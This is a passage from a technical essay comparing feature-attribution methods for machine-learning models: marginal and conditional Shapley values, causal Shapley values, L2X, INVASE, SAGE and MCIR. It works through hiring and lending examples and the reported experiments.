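Datta and colleagues call their measure causal. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, set out what that claim requires. They were responding to attempts to "improve" SHAP by making its software use conditional replacement, as its definition does. In their view the software was right and the definition was wrong. Their argument has four steps:

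1. The thing to explain is the output of an algorithm. For a loan model this is the predicted risk, and not whether the borrower eventually defaults.
2. The inputs of an algorithm cause its output. The entry "income" on a form is a different variable from the applicant's actual income, even though the two normally have the same value.
3. To find the effect of some inputs, one sets them to the values of interest and leaves the rest alone. Typing a different income into the form doesn't change the applicant, so the other entries keep their usual joint distribution.
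4. The average output is then the average of f(x_S, X_R) with X_R drawn from P(X_R), which is marginal replacement.

In Judea Pearl's notation, this average is E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" marks a value that someone sets. In the ordinary conditional expectation, E[Y | X_S = x_S], the value is only observed. Observing that an applicant is a woman makes it less likely that she can lift heavy weights, so a score for gender based on this expectation includes some of the effect of lifting ability.

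The second step concerns only the entries on the form, so nobody needs to know how income, age and health affect one another in the world. This also limits what the result means. If gender has no influence, changing the gender entry would not change the decision. But a rejected woman might have been accepted if she had been born a man, because she might then have been stronger.

This distinction may explain why Sarpong and Commey sound more cautious. They warn that most attribution methods measure associations, which can be interpreted as causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions. The assumptions matter for claims about the applicant's life, but Janzing and colleagues make claims only about the program.

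*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option for people who want to include the effects that features have on each other in the world. It scores a feature's total effect on the prediction and splits it into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. If gender affects strength, gender would receive a share of the hiring decision, all of it indirect, but it would receive nothing if some third factor produced the correlation. The analyst therefore has to know or assume which of these is true.

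Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests, but these add little to the argument. They used linear models on simulated data and on movement records from smartphones, and defined a feature's correct score as its coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal replacement came closer to this score than conditional replacement did. But for a linear model, marginal replacement gives exactly this score when there is no sampling error, so the tests were almost bound to favor it.

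### Credit for an input that the model ignores

The clearest drawback of conditional replacement is that it can give credit to an input the model doesn't use, as it did with body mass index in the health survey. Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. Under conditional replacement, the Shapley value of x₂ is x₁/2 − 1/4, which is 1/4 when x₁ = 1 and −1/4 when x₁ = 0. Under marginal replacement, it is always zero.

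The same happens to the woman who can lift heavy weights. Under conditional replacement, her gender adds −0.4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for a Shapley value of −0.2. Her lifting ability adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes second, for a value of 0.7. Marginal replacement gives 0 for gender and 0.5 for lifting ability. The conditional scores reflect the fact that this woman was recommended although few women are, but the −0.2 does not mean that the classifier penalised her for being a woman.

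In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found the same effect in medical data. They fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional replacement still gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

This doesn't contradict the rule that an input which never changes anything must score zero, because the Shapley value is computed from a table with one number for each subset of features, not directly from the model. In the hiring example, adding gender to the empty set changes the number in the table, so the rule doesn't require gender to score zero, even though gender never changes the model's output. The theorem that only one method satisfies the Shapley axioms therefore doesn't determine how to fill in the table.

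Conditional replacement also requires estimating how the removed features are distributed among similar cases, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that this estimate can fail badly. Suppose an analyst averages only over recorded cases that exactly match the person on the kept features. If each of the person's values occurs nowhere else in the data, keeping any single feature leaves only the person's own record. The first feature in each order then receives all the credit, so averaging over orders gives every feature the same score. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of random noise gave body mass index and sex identical scores. Accepting near matches reduces the problem, but there is no obvious rule for how near they should be.

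They prefer to replace missing features with fixed values from a chosen comparison case. A feature the model doesn't use then always scores zero. The analyst can also choose a comparison case that suits the purpose of the explanation. For a rejected loan applicant, the case could have the applicant's own age, so that the explanation contains only things the applicant can change. However, the analyst has to justify the choice, and combining values from two cases can still produce an unrealistic input.

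### Inputs that never occur

That last problem is the main objection to marginal replacement. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) studies it in a common measure of a feature's importance across a whole dataset. The measure shuffles the feature's column, which applies marginal replacement to every row, and records how much the model's errors grow.

In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features all had a weight of 1, so they should have been equally important. When all ten were independent, random forests and neural networks gave the correct ranking. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, both kinds of model ranked those two above the other three with a weight of 1, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models still gave the correct ranking.

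The difference comes from how a flexible model behaves where it has no data. In a smaller example, Hooker and Mentch let the outcome depend only on x₁ and made x₂ closely correlated with x₁, so nearly all the training points lie along a diagonal. Near the diagonal, the forest's output correctly depends only on x₁. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree's prediction comes from training points at one end of the diagonal or the other, so the output also depends on x₂. Shuffling moves many points into those corners, which makes x₂ appear to matter.

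Whether the shuffled score is wrong depends on what it is supposed to describe. The forest does respond to x₂ in the corners, so a description of the forest as a function would have to include that. Hooker and Mentch judge the score as a description of the process that produced the data, and by that standard it is wrong. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) uses the same standard, extends the objection to SHAP, and proposes restricted forms of shuffling that keep new points closer to the data. It reports that these are much better at identifying the variables that matter in that process.

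Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) describe a case that is harder for defenders of marginal replacement to answer in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They generated datasets of 10,000 points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all 20 values are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In the 1% of points that are outliers, the first five values are close to one of these numbers and the remaining fifteen are close to the other. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy. A good explanation of a detection should give the highest scores to the first five features, because they break the pattern.

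Marginal replacement failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement had a far lower error rate. Marginal replacement fails because combining two normal points often mixes zeros and ones, which the model treats as abnormal, so the method creates new outliers when it is used to explain an existing one. The scores may still describe how the model responds to such mixtures, but someone who uses an outlier detector wants to know which readings are abnormal, and here the marginal scores often give the wrong answer even though the model is right.

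### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues tested their distinction between explaining the model and explaining the data on one case of each.

One experiment used loans from the lending site LendingClub and a logistic regression that predicts default. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten of them were replaced with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from marginal rather than conditional replacement. This result was largely guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the output by exactly the feature's marginal score. The experiment still shows the problem with the conditional ranking, which can lead an applicant to work on a feature that the bank's model doesn't use.

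One experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores, because conditional replacement gives some credit to the dropped genes.

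Conditional scores share credit between correlated features. For example, suppose f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If all three features are independent, their scores are 1, 2 and 3. If only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with correlation ρ, the conditional scores are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so the scores of x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

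Frye and colleagues provide more direct evidence that conditional scores describe the data. They trained a random forest on ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a person had taken ecstasy, to predict whether the person had taken LSD. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. These average gains agreed with the original forest's conditional scores.

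Credit can also be shared among correlated features without conditional replacement. Chen and colleagues repeated the gene experiment with marginal scores and an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, and recovered about as many of the true genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the calculations for conditional replacement took six hours on a laptop. For linear models at least, a biologist might do better to switch to an elastic net than to use conditional replacement.

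### Measuring use through a proxy

Replacing gender in either way does not show whether a classifier uses a proxy for it. For example, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on the census income data, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex was zero, but its conditional score stayed close to that of the original network.

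Suppose that, for every real person, sex can be calculated from the other features. A developer can then replace sex in the model with that calculation. The new model makes identical decisions about every real person, but its marginal score for sex is zero because it has no input for sex. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal scores can hide a model's dependence on sex. The zero correctly shows that the model doesn't use sex directly, but it isn't evidence that the model's decisions are independent of sex.

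A conditional score does not prove proxy use either. In the hiring example, the score is nonzero because lifting ability correlates with gender, and it would be the same whether the company chose the lifting test for business reasons or as a cover for discrimination. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional scores could help find a sensitive feature that a model implicitly depends on, but note that simple correlations could also do this.

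Datta and colleagues look for proxies. Many inputs may correlate with gender, but only some of them produce a gender gap in the decisions. An input with high influence on that gap has the two properties that matter in a proxy, since it correlates with gender and affects the output.

But redrawing one input at a time can miss proxies, just as it can miss influence on a single person's result. Suppose the company records three lifting tests that always agree, and the classifier follows the majority. If one test is redrawn, the other two still form a majority, so each test has an influence of 0 on the gap. Redrawing all three together removes the entire gap of 0.8. The Shapley value divides this 0.8 equally, giving each test about 0.27.

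*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) measures how far a sensitive feature affects outcomes through related features. The procedure doesn't require retraining the model or knowing how it works. It could detect indirect influence in the network that Frye and colleagues adjusted, where a check on direct use finds nothing.

### Inputs that duplicate one another

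Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, argue that when two Shapley methods divide credit differently among correlated inputs, they are estimating different quantities, and neither has necessarily failed. They also propose a measure of a feature's unique information about the model's output. It divides the mutual information between the feature and the output, conditional on a few closely related features, by the information that all of these features together carry about the output.

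In the hiring example, if each feature is the only one related to the other, gender scores 0 and lifting ability scores about 0.47. Like influence, the measure shows that the model doesn't use gender, but it does so without creating impossible applicants. In the experiments, the measure had its clearest advantage when the researchers added near-copies of features to the data. Comparisons on real data were mixed.

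It still doesn't measure how much the classifier uses each input. If gender and lifting ability matched for every applicant, neither would add information beyond the other, so both would score 0 even though the classifier depends entirely on lifting ability.

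## Mutual information as the criterion for choosing inputs

When two features carry the same information, a score for unique information can give both of them zero. Choosing features for a short explanation therefore requires valuing them as a set. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen and colleagues look for the set that carries the most information about the model's output.

### The objective

An explainer, in their sense, is a rule that takes an input x and returns a set S of k features. X_S stands for the values of the selected features and Y for the model's output. Among all such rules, they look for the one that maximises

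I(X_S; Y)

The user chooses k. In the experiments, k was 10 for words in film reviews of up to 400 words, 1 for sentences in reviews of up to 15 sentences, and 4 for patches in images of handwritten digits divided into 49 patches.

The control-flow example from Huang and Marques-Silva shows the benefit of choosing inputs separately for each case. The three inputs are fair coin flips, and the output is x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. A fixed pair of inputs provides at most 0.5 bits of information about the output. For example, x₁ and x₂ determine the output when x₁ is 1 but give no information about it when x₁ is 0. An explainer that selects x₁ and x₂ when x₁ is 1, and x₁ and x₃ when x₁ is 0, provides the full 1 bit, also with k = 2.

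### The shortest message

Mutual information is an average over all inputs, so it isn't obvious what it requires for a particular one. Chen and colleagues answer this in their Theorem 1. The best set for an input x is the one that minimises

Σ P(y | x) log₂ [1 / P(y | x_S)]

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. An explainer that makes this choice for every input maximises I(X_S; Y). Conversely, every explainer that maximises I(X_S; Y) makes this choice, except perhaps for inputs with a total probability of zero.

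The sum is the expected length of a message from a sender who knows the output to a receiver who sees only the selected values. An efficient code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p. The sender and receiver base their code on P(Y | x_S), the receiver's forecast, but the actual output follows P(Y | x). The best features are therefore the ones that minimize the expected message length.

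The moving company's classifier recommends the woman who can lift heavy weights. If the receiver sees her lifting ability, the recommendation is certain and the message takes 0 bits. If the receiver sees only her gender, the recommendation has probability 0.1 and the message takes 3.32 bits. If the receiver sees no features, the message takes 1 bit. Seeing her gender therefore makes the message 2.32 bits longer, although seeing gender shortens the message by 0.53 bits on average across applicants.

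So the criterion tends to select features that support the prediction and leave out those that count against it, which readers may never learn about. A list of scores can include both kinds. For example, conditional replacement gave this woman's gender a Shapley value of −0.2.

The proof uses the fact that I(X_S; Y) equals H(Y) minus the average message length. H(Y) is the same for every explainer, so maximizing I(X_S; Y) means minimizing that average. An explainer can choose a set separately for each input, so it achieves the lowest average by choosing the set with the shortest message each time. If several sets tie, it can choose any of them.

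This argument assumes that P(Y | x_S) is the right forecast for someone who sees the selected values. Chen and colleagues use the fixed-subset conditional, the distribution of the output given the values of a subset chosen without looking at the input. But their explainer looks at the input to choose features, so the theorem can fail if that choice reveals information about the output that the features' values do not.

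P(Y | x_S) is also the model's average output under conditional replacement, so the criterion can select an input that the model ignores. Suppose a classifier recommends everyone who passes at least two of three independent tests, and half of all applicants pass each test. The application form also has an "overall result" field that always agrees with the majority of the tests, but the classifier doesn't use it. For k = 1, the criterion selects this field because showing it reduces the message to 0 bits, whereas showing a recommended applicant's pass on one test leaves 0.42 bits. The field lets someone predict the output perfectly, even though its influence is zero.

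### Cross-entropy and divergence

The message length in Theorem 1 is a cross-entropy. INVASE, a later method that also selects features separately for each input, instead minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's output with all features and its output with the selected ones. For a given input the two criteria rank all subsets identically:

D(P(Y | x) ‖ P(Y | x_S)) = Σ P(y | x) log₂ [1 / P(y | x_S)] − H(Y | X = x)

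The last term is the entropy of the model's output for this input. It doesn't depend on S, so it lowers the figure for every subset by the same amount.

Suppose a model gives an applicant a 0.8 probability of approval. One subset of inputs leads to a forecast of 0.7 and another to 0.5. Relative to the model's prediction, the two forecasts have cross-entropies of 0.76 and 1 bit, and divergences of 0.04 and 0.28 bits. The forecasts differ by 0.24 bits by either measure.

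The same identity holds for averages over all inputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) use it in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* to show that no predictor restricted to X_S approximates the full model more closely than conditional replacement does.

Divergence is easier to interpret than cross-entropy. A divergence of zero means that the selected features reproduce the model's output exactly, whereas the lowest possible cross-entropy depends on how uncertain the model is. But an analyst can estimate cross-entropy from a sample of outputs without knowing the probabilities behind them.

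### Exclusive-or, duplicates and the size of the set

In the exclusive-or function, whose output is 1 exactly when two fair coins differ, the coins together carry 1 bit of information about the output, but neither carries any alone. A procedure that builds the set one feature at a time therefore cannot reliably find the pair. If the two coins are among ten features and the other eight are noise, all ten tie at the first step, and a random choice picks one of the coins a fifth of the time. If one of the other eight instead carries even 0.01 bits, the procedure always takes it first, and with k = 2 it finishes with 0.01 bits instead of 1.

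Starting from the full set and removing inputs one at a time would work, because dropping either coin loses the whole bit. Comparing all sets of size k would also work, but there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 10 words out of 400. Chen and colleagues avoid this search by training a network to select the inputs.

One test dataset in Learning to Explain is a continuous version of exclusive-or with ten normally distributed features. The output depends only on the product of the first two, so neither is informative alone. The paper's method tied for the best result with SHAP and DeepLIFT, a method that traces a neural network's output back to its inputs. Valuing features jointly therefore gave it no advantage over SHAP here, since Shapley values also account for combinations of features.

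When two features are identical, the criterion gives no basis for choosing between them, so the theorem permits selecting either one, or choosing at random. Once one is selected, the other adds nothing, and any different feature that shortens the message will be selected next. This is sensible for a reader who wants to predict the output but less useful to an auditor. If every man could lift heavy weights and no woman could, the explanation of a hiring decision might show either gender or lifting ability, regardless of which one the classifier uses. When two features are almost identical, a small error in estimating P(Y | x_S) can determine which one is selected.

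A fixed k is a problem when explaining some predictions takes more inputs than explaining others. For example, if a lender approves only applicants who meet three independent conditions, and half of all applicants meet each condition, it approves one applicant in eight.

| Features shown | Message for an approved applicant | Message for an applicant who fails one condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 bits | 0.19 bits |
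| Best one | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Best two | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| All three | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With k = 1, the refusal can be explained completely, but the approval cannot. With k = 3, the refused applicant sees the failed condition alongside two that they met, and the explanation doesn't show which of the three led to the refusal.

Alternatively, the method can subtract a penalty for each feature and let the number of features vary. With a penalty of 0.5 bits per feature, the approved applicant gets all three conditions, since each saves one bit. The refused applicant gets none, because the failed condition saves only 0.19 bits. The saving is small because refusals are so common that they are nearly predictable without any features. Any penalty below 0.19 bits gives the sensible result of three features for the approved applicant and one for the refused applicant, but finding such a penalty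 requires knowing the model fairly well.

For their synthetic data, Chen and colleagues set k to the true number of relevant features, which nobody knows for a real model.

### Dividing information into scores

Scores avoid the question of size. The method that Covert and colleagues propose, called SAGE, values a set of features by how much it lowers the model's average loss:

v(S) = (average loss with no features) − (average loss with the features in S)

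SAGE replaces the hidden features with values drawn conditional on the features in S. If the loss is cross-entropy and the model is the best possible one, v(S) is exactly I(Y; X_S). SAGE then uses the Shapley value to divide the total among the features, so each feature's score is a weighted average of I(Y; Xᵢ | X_S) over all sets S that leave out feature i. The scores describe a whole dataset. Y is normally the true outcome, but the same calculation works with the model's own output.

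| Feature | Information alone | Information after all others | SAGE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either coin in exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either of two identical features that determine Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lifting ability in the hiring example | 1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Gender in the hiring example | 0.53 | 0 | 0.27 |

Covert and colleagues point out that simpler measures correspond to the middle columns. Training a model on one feature at a time misses features that are informative only in combination, and removing one feature at a time gives duplicates no credit. SAGE avoids both errors, but it gives each coin and each duplicate the same score of 0.5, even though a reader needs both coins and only one of the duplicates.

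High Shapley scores are therefore a poor guide to choosing a subset of features. Suppose an output records two independent facts, one worth 1 bit and the other 0.4 bits. Two identical features each reveal the first fact, and a third feature reveals the second. The duplicates split the credit for the first fact and score 0.5 each, while the third feature scores 0.4. Taking the top two gives 1 bit, but taking one duplicate and the third feature would give 1.4 bits. Sarpong and Commey cite similar counterexamples from Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, and conclude that the Shapley axioms alone don't make scores suitable for selecting subsets.

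Covert and colleagues also prove that SAGE scores give the best additive approximation to v under weighted least squares. Adding up the scores in a subset gives an estimate of the information in it, but this estimate can be far off. In the table, it is 0.5 both for one coin, where the true value is 0, and for one duplicate, where the true value is 1.

They tested the approximation on five datasets. For each one, they drew between 1,500 and 5,000 random subsets of features, retrained a model on every subset, and correlated the model's performance with the subset's total score. For SAGE, the correlation ranged from 0.99 on bank marketing data to 0.49 on handwritten digits. Removing one feature at a time did badly on the digits, with a correlation of −0.45, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. However, the ordinary shuffling test matched SAGE to two decimal places on all five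 datasets. SAGE had a clearer advantage when they used the rankings to choose the most informative pixels.

These experiments don't test the link with mutual information, because the software used marginal replacement. To estimate the scores, it draws a random case and a random order of features, reveals the features one by one, and records how much each lowers the loss. In the hiring example, marginal replacement changes the result to 1 for lifting ability and 0 for gender. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that marginal scores reflect more of the model's mechanism and less of the information in each feature. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) lists conditional and marginal SAGE as two variants.

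### Explaining the uncertainty of one prediction

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) computes each feature's contribution to the entropy of an individual output. The aim is to explain why a model is unsure, whereas most methods explain only what it predicts.

If a bank approves 95% of applicants, the entropy of its decision is 0.29 bits before anything is known about a new applicant. If the applicant's patchy payment history lowers the probability of approval to 0.5, the entropy rises to 1 bit, so the history contributes 0.71 bits of uncertainty. A feature that reduces uncertainty about the decision has a negative contribution.

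Learning a feature can make a forecast more certain but less accurate. For the woman who can lift, learning her gender lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47, because the forecast becomes a fairly confident "not recommended". That forecast is wrong, so the message length in Theorem 1 rises from 1 bit to 3.32. Her gender would therefore score well on entropy reduction but fail the selection criterion.

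Watson and colleagues connect these scores to tests of conditional independence and give procedures with guaranteed error rates for finite samples. They suggest using the scores to detect when new data differ from the training data, or to decide which missing value is worth collecting.

### Unique information and its evidence

MCIR, the measure from Sengupta and colleagues, does not spread shared information over the features that share it. It compares U, the information that a feature adds to a neighbourhood of correlated features, with J, the information that all of them carry together:

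C = 2U / (U + J)

The score lies between 0 and 1. For lifting ability, with gender as its neighbour, the formula turns the plain ratio U/J of 0.47 into a score of 0.64.

If the neighbourhood carries no information about the output, U equals J and the normalised score is 1, however small U is. A feature that provides only a thousandth of a bit can therefore outrank lifting ability. Sengupta and colleagues exclude empty neighbourhoods from their comparisons for this reason, but a neighbourhood of uninformative features causes the same problem.

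Exclusive-or is also a problem here. The two coins are independent, so a search for correlated features won't make them neighbours, and each coin then has U = 0 and scores 0. If an analyst named them as neighbours by hand, both would score 1.

The clearest evidence for MCIR comes from a simulation of household electricity use with four real drivers. Sengupta and colleagues added up to 40 near-copies of the main driver and measured how much the ranking of the four changed, from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal). With 40 copies, the score was 0.53 for MCIR and 1.33 for plain mutual information. With five copies, MCIR did worse, scoring 0.47 against 0 for plain mutual information. Adding copies should not directly affect the ranking by plain mutual information, because the information one feature carries about the output doesn't depend on which other columns exist. The change in that ranking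 must therefore come from a difference in the model's output or from estimation error, which makes the test less informative about MCIR's definition.

A second simulation compared MCIR with two older approaches, LOCO and Shapley effects. LOCO refits the model without each feature in turn and measures the increase in loss. A regional version does this separately for different kinds of cases. Shapley effects divide the variance of the output among the features. The figures are averages over ten runs.

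| Method | Share of the four real drivers in the top four | Credit given to correlated proxies | Loss of fit as top features are removed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCIR | 0.83 | 1% | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| LOCO | 0.78 | 1% | 0.48 | 1.8 |
| Regional LOCO | 0.85 | 1% | 0.54 | 2.0 |
| Shapley effects | 0.38 | 66% | 0.68 | 14.3 |

MCIR was by far the fastest, but it found the real drivers only about as well as LOCO, given how much the results varied between runs. Shapley effects gave two thirds of the credit to proxies and still came first in the removal test. A method that shares credit among correlated features gives some to proxies by design, so the third column counts against Shapley effects only if the aim is to find unique information.

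Results on other data are mixed. In one experiment, the features were 2,048 numbers that a neural network had computed from each photograph. Replacing the 128 features that MCIR ranked highest lowered a classifier's accuracy from 0.96 to 0.84, while replacing the top 128 from plain mutual information lowered it only to 0.90. MCIR did worse on forecasts of electricity demand for five Norwegian areas. In all five, removing features in MCIR's order damaged the forecasts more slowly than removing them in the order given by plain mutual information, SHAP or a kernel-based measure of dependence.

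Estimating conditional information from a limited sample is difficult. Two standard estimators, applied to the same simulated data and neighbourhoods, agreed on fewer than six of the top ten features on average. Larger neighbourhoods can capture more of the overlap between features, but they make the estimates worse. With the faster estimator, the rank correlation between a feature ranking from 2,000 cases and one from 5,000 cases fell from 0.64 with one neighbour to 0.31 with twelve.

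## Training a network to select the inputs

In *Learning to Explain* (L2X), Chen and colleagues train two neural networks together instead of estimating mutual information directly. The selector picks k features of each input, and the predictor learns to reproduce the model's output from those features alone. The selector learns to pick features that make the predictor more accurate. Later methods, including INVASE, VIBI and AIM, keep this pair of networks but change how the selector picks features.

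### A lower bound on the information

Theorem 1 defines the best subset through P(Y | x_S), the distribution of the model's output given the selected values. For a complex model nobody can compute this distribution, so L2X substitutes the predictor's forecast, Q(Y | x_S). A wrong forecast costs more bits on average than the right one, which gives

I(X_S; Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ Q(Y | X_S)]

The two sides are equal only if the forecast is exactly right. As in the proof of Theorem 1, H(Y) does not affect the choice, so training maximises the average log probability that the predictor gives to the model's output.

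In the hiring example, an applicant's gender carries 0.53 bits about the decision. The correct forecasts are 0.9 for men and 0.1 for women. If a half-trained predictor forecasts 0.8 and 0.2, the right-hand side is only 0.48 bits, so gender looks slightly less informative than it is. This can distort the selection, because the predictor is trained mostly on the subsets that the selector already chooses often. The predictor may make poor forecasts from a good subset that is rarely chosen, and training then does little to make the selector choose that subset again.

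In principle, every subset needs its own forecast, and there are 211,876 ways to pick 4 patches out of 49. L2X uses one network for all the subsets. The network always takes a full-size input, with zeros in place of the hidden features. Each word enters the network as a vector of numbers, and hiding the word sets the whole vector to zero.

The predictor doesn't receive the mask separately, so it can't distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero. Continuous features, which Chen and colleagues assume in their derivation, are almost never exactly zero. In their digit images, however, black pixels are also zeros, so a hidden patch looks the same as an all-black one.

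### Drawing k features with the Gumbel-softmax trick

Neural networks learn by gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a tiny change in each of a network's weights. Selection is all or nothing, so a tiny change in the selector usually leaves the selected subset exactly as it was, and the gradient is zero. L2X gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which makes one draw as follows:

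1. The selector gives each feature i a probability pᵢ.
2. The method adds random noise Gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ) to ln pᵢ, where uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The feature with the highest total is then a random draw with exactly the probabilities pᵢ.
3. Instead of picking the highest total outright, the method turns the totals into weights that add up to 1:

Cᵢ = exp[(ln pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ] / Σⱼ exp[(ln pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ]

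A lower temperature τ brings the weights closer to 1 for one feature and 0 for the others. Two features with totals of 1.0 and 0.8 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12 at τ = 0.1, the temperature in L2X, and 0.55 and 0.45 at τ = 1. The weights change smoothly with the probabilities, so a gradient can pass from the predictor's error back to the selector.

To select k features, L2X makes k independent draws and gives each feature its highest weight across the draws. The predictor receives the input multiplied by these weights.

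Several draws can pick the same feature, so the predictor often trains on fewer than k features. If k is 4 and the selector has correctly spread its probability evenly over the four features that matter, four draws pick all four only 9% of the time and pick 2.7 different features on average. With ten equally likely words and k = 10, the average is 6.5. In the exclusive-or problem, where one coin gives no information without the other, two draws include both coins at most half of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme yields at most k features, and chose it because it is easier to make smooth than drawing without repeats.

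### Training and use

For each input, training tries to raise

Σ P(y | x) log Q(y | V ⊙ x)

where the sum runs over the possible outputs and V ⊙ x is the input multiplied, feature by feature, by the weights V. Each step takes a small batch of inputs with the model's output probabilities, draws fresh noise and updates both networks together. L2X needs no true labels and no access to the model's internals, and during training it queries the model only on complete inputs. The joint updates carry a risk, since the predictor may learn to infer the output from which features the selector picked, and later researchers found that this happens.

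To explain a new prediction, L2X drops the noise and runs the selector once on the input. The selector ranks the features by weight and returns the top k. LIME and KernelSHAP each need thousands of runs of the original model per explanation. LIME uses these runs to fit a separate linear model to randomly altered copies of each input.

### The results of 2018

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four synthetic tasks in which they knew the relevant features. For each task, they trained a neural network and compared how highly six explanation methods ranked the relevant features across 10,000 cases.

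| Task | What determines the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | The product of features 1 and 2 | L2X, SHAP and DeepLIFT tied for best |
| Orange skin | The sum of the squares of features 1 to 4 | All methods nearly perfect, L2X and LIME the most stable |
| Nonlinear additive | A sum of four terms, one for each of features 1 to 4 | L2X best |
| Switch | Features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9, depending on feature 1 | L2X best |

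The switch task has a control-flow feature, so it suits a method that can choose a different subset of features for each case. The additive task is a stranger test because one feature dominates. Its first term is −100 sin(2x₁), while the other three terms together usually come to less than 10, so feature 1 alone determines the output in more than nine cases out of ten. The other three "relevant" features carry very little information, so any method would struggle to separate them from noise.

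The main experiment on real data used film reviews, which averaged 231 words, and a classifier that labelled them positive or negative with 90% accuracy. L2X selected ten words from each review. When Chen and colleagues blanked out the other words and reran the classifier, it returned its original label for 90.8% of reviews. They also showed the ten words to paid online readers, who agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of 500 reviews.

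Readers of complete reviews scored 83.3% in an earlier study, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the selected words can help people understand the model. But the comparison may favour the ten words, because their 84.4% score excludes every review whose selected words seemed neutral to the readers.

A second classifier processed the reviews sentence by sentence. With only one sentence per review, it produced its original label in about 84% of cases, and human readers agreed with it in 77.4%. In a third experiment, a classifier distinguished handwritten threes from eights with 99.7% accuracy. With only four of each image's 49 patches, it produced the same answer in 95.8% of cases.

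These figures are high for a selection of only ten words out of 231. But the published results include them only for L2X, with no competing method or random selection for comparison. Guessing would match a two-way classifier about half the time, and critics later objected to judging explanations by running a model on mostly blank inputs.

### INVASE: a penalty instead of a fixed number

The user of L2X has to choose k, and one k serves every input. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number of features vary. Their selector gives each feature its own probability πᵢ and makes a separate yes-or-no choice for each. Nothing forces the choices to add up to a particular number, so the loss includes a charge for every feature shown:

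D(P(Y | x) ‖ Q(Y | x_S)) + λ|S|

λ is the penalty for each selected feature, so a larger λ produces shorter explanations. In the previous section, this penalty led to explanations of different lengths for the lender's approvals and refusals. According to a later summary with the same title, *INVASE* (2021), the aim was to avoid over-explanation, which can happen when users must fix the number of features.

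INVASE doesn't smooth the mask. It draws real zeros and ones and estimates the gradient from the losses that result, using the score-function method, also known as REINFORCE. If ℓ(m) is the loss with mask m, and b is any number that doesn't depend on the mask, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the selector's weights is

E[(ℓ(m) − b) ∇ log P(m | x)]

The selector makes a mask more likely if the mask's loss was lower than b and less likely if it was higher. The choice of b doesn't affect the average update, but it greatly affects the noise.

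Suppose the selector shows a feature half of the time, and the loss is 1.0 with the feature and 1.2 without it. With b = 0, the estimated gradient for the feature's log-odds is 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 when the selector shows the feature and −0.5 × 1.2 = −0.6 when it doesn't. The average is −0.05, and its negative sign is correct because showing the feature more often would reduce the loss. But each estimate is at least ten times that size, and half of them have the wrong sign. With b = 1.0, the two estimates are 0 and −0.1, which have the same average and far less noise.

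INVASE gets b from a third network, the baseline, which predicts the output from all the features, so ℓ(m) − b roughly measures how much the mask reduces accuracy. In reinforcement learning, this arrangement is called actor-critic, with the selector as the actor and the predictor as the critic.

A selector that chooses each feature independently, with a penalty λ for each one shown, can fail on the exclusive-or of two coins. Assume that the predictor already makes the best forecast for every subset. Showing the first coin reduces the loss by 1 bit if the second is also visible and by nothing otherwise, so the expected reduction equals the probability that the selector shows the second coin. If the selector starts by showing each coin 10% of the time and λ is 0.2 bits, the expected reduction of 0.1 bits is smaller than the penalty, and training drives both probabilities to zero, even though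 showing both coins would reduce the loss by 1 bit for a total penalty of 0.4 bits. Starting from 50% avoids this failure, which suggests that the selector should begin by showing many features and learn which to hide.

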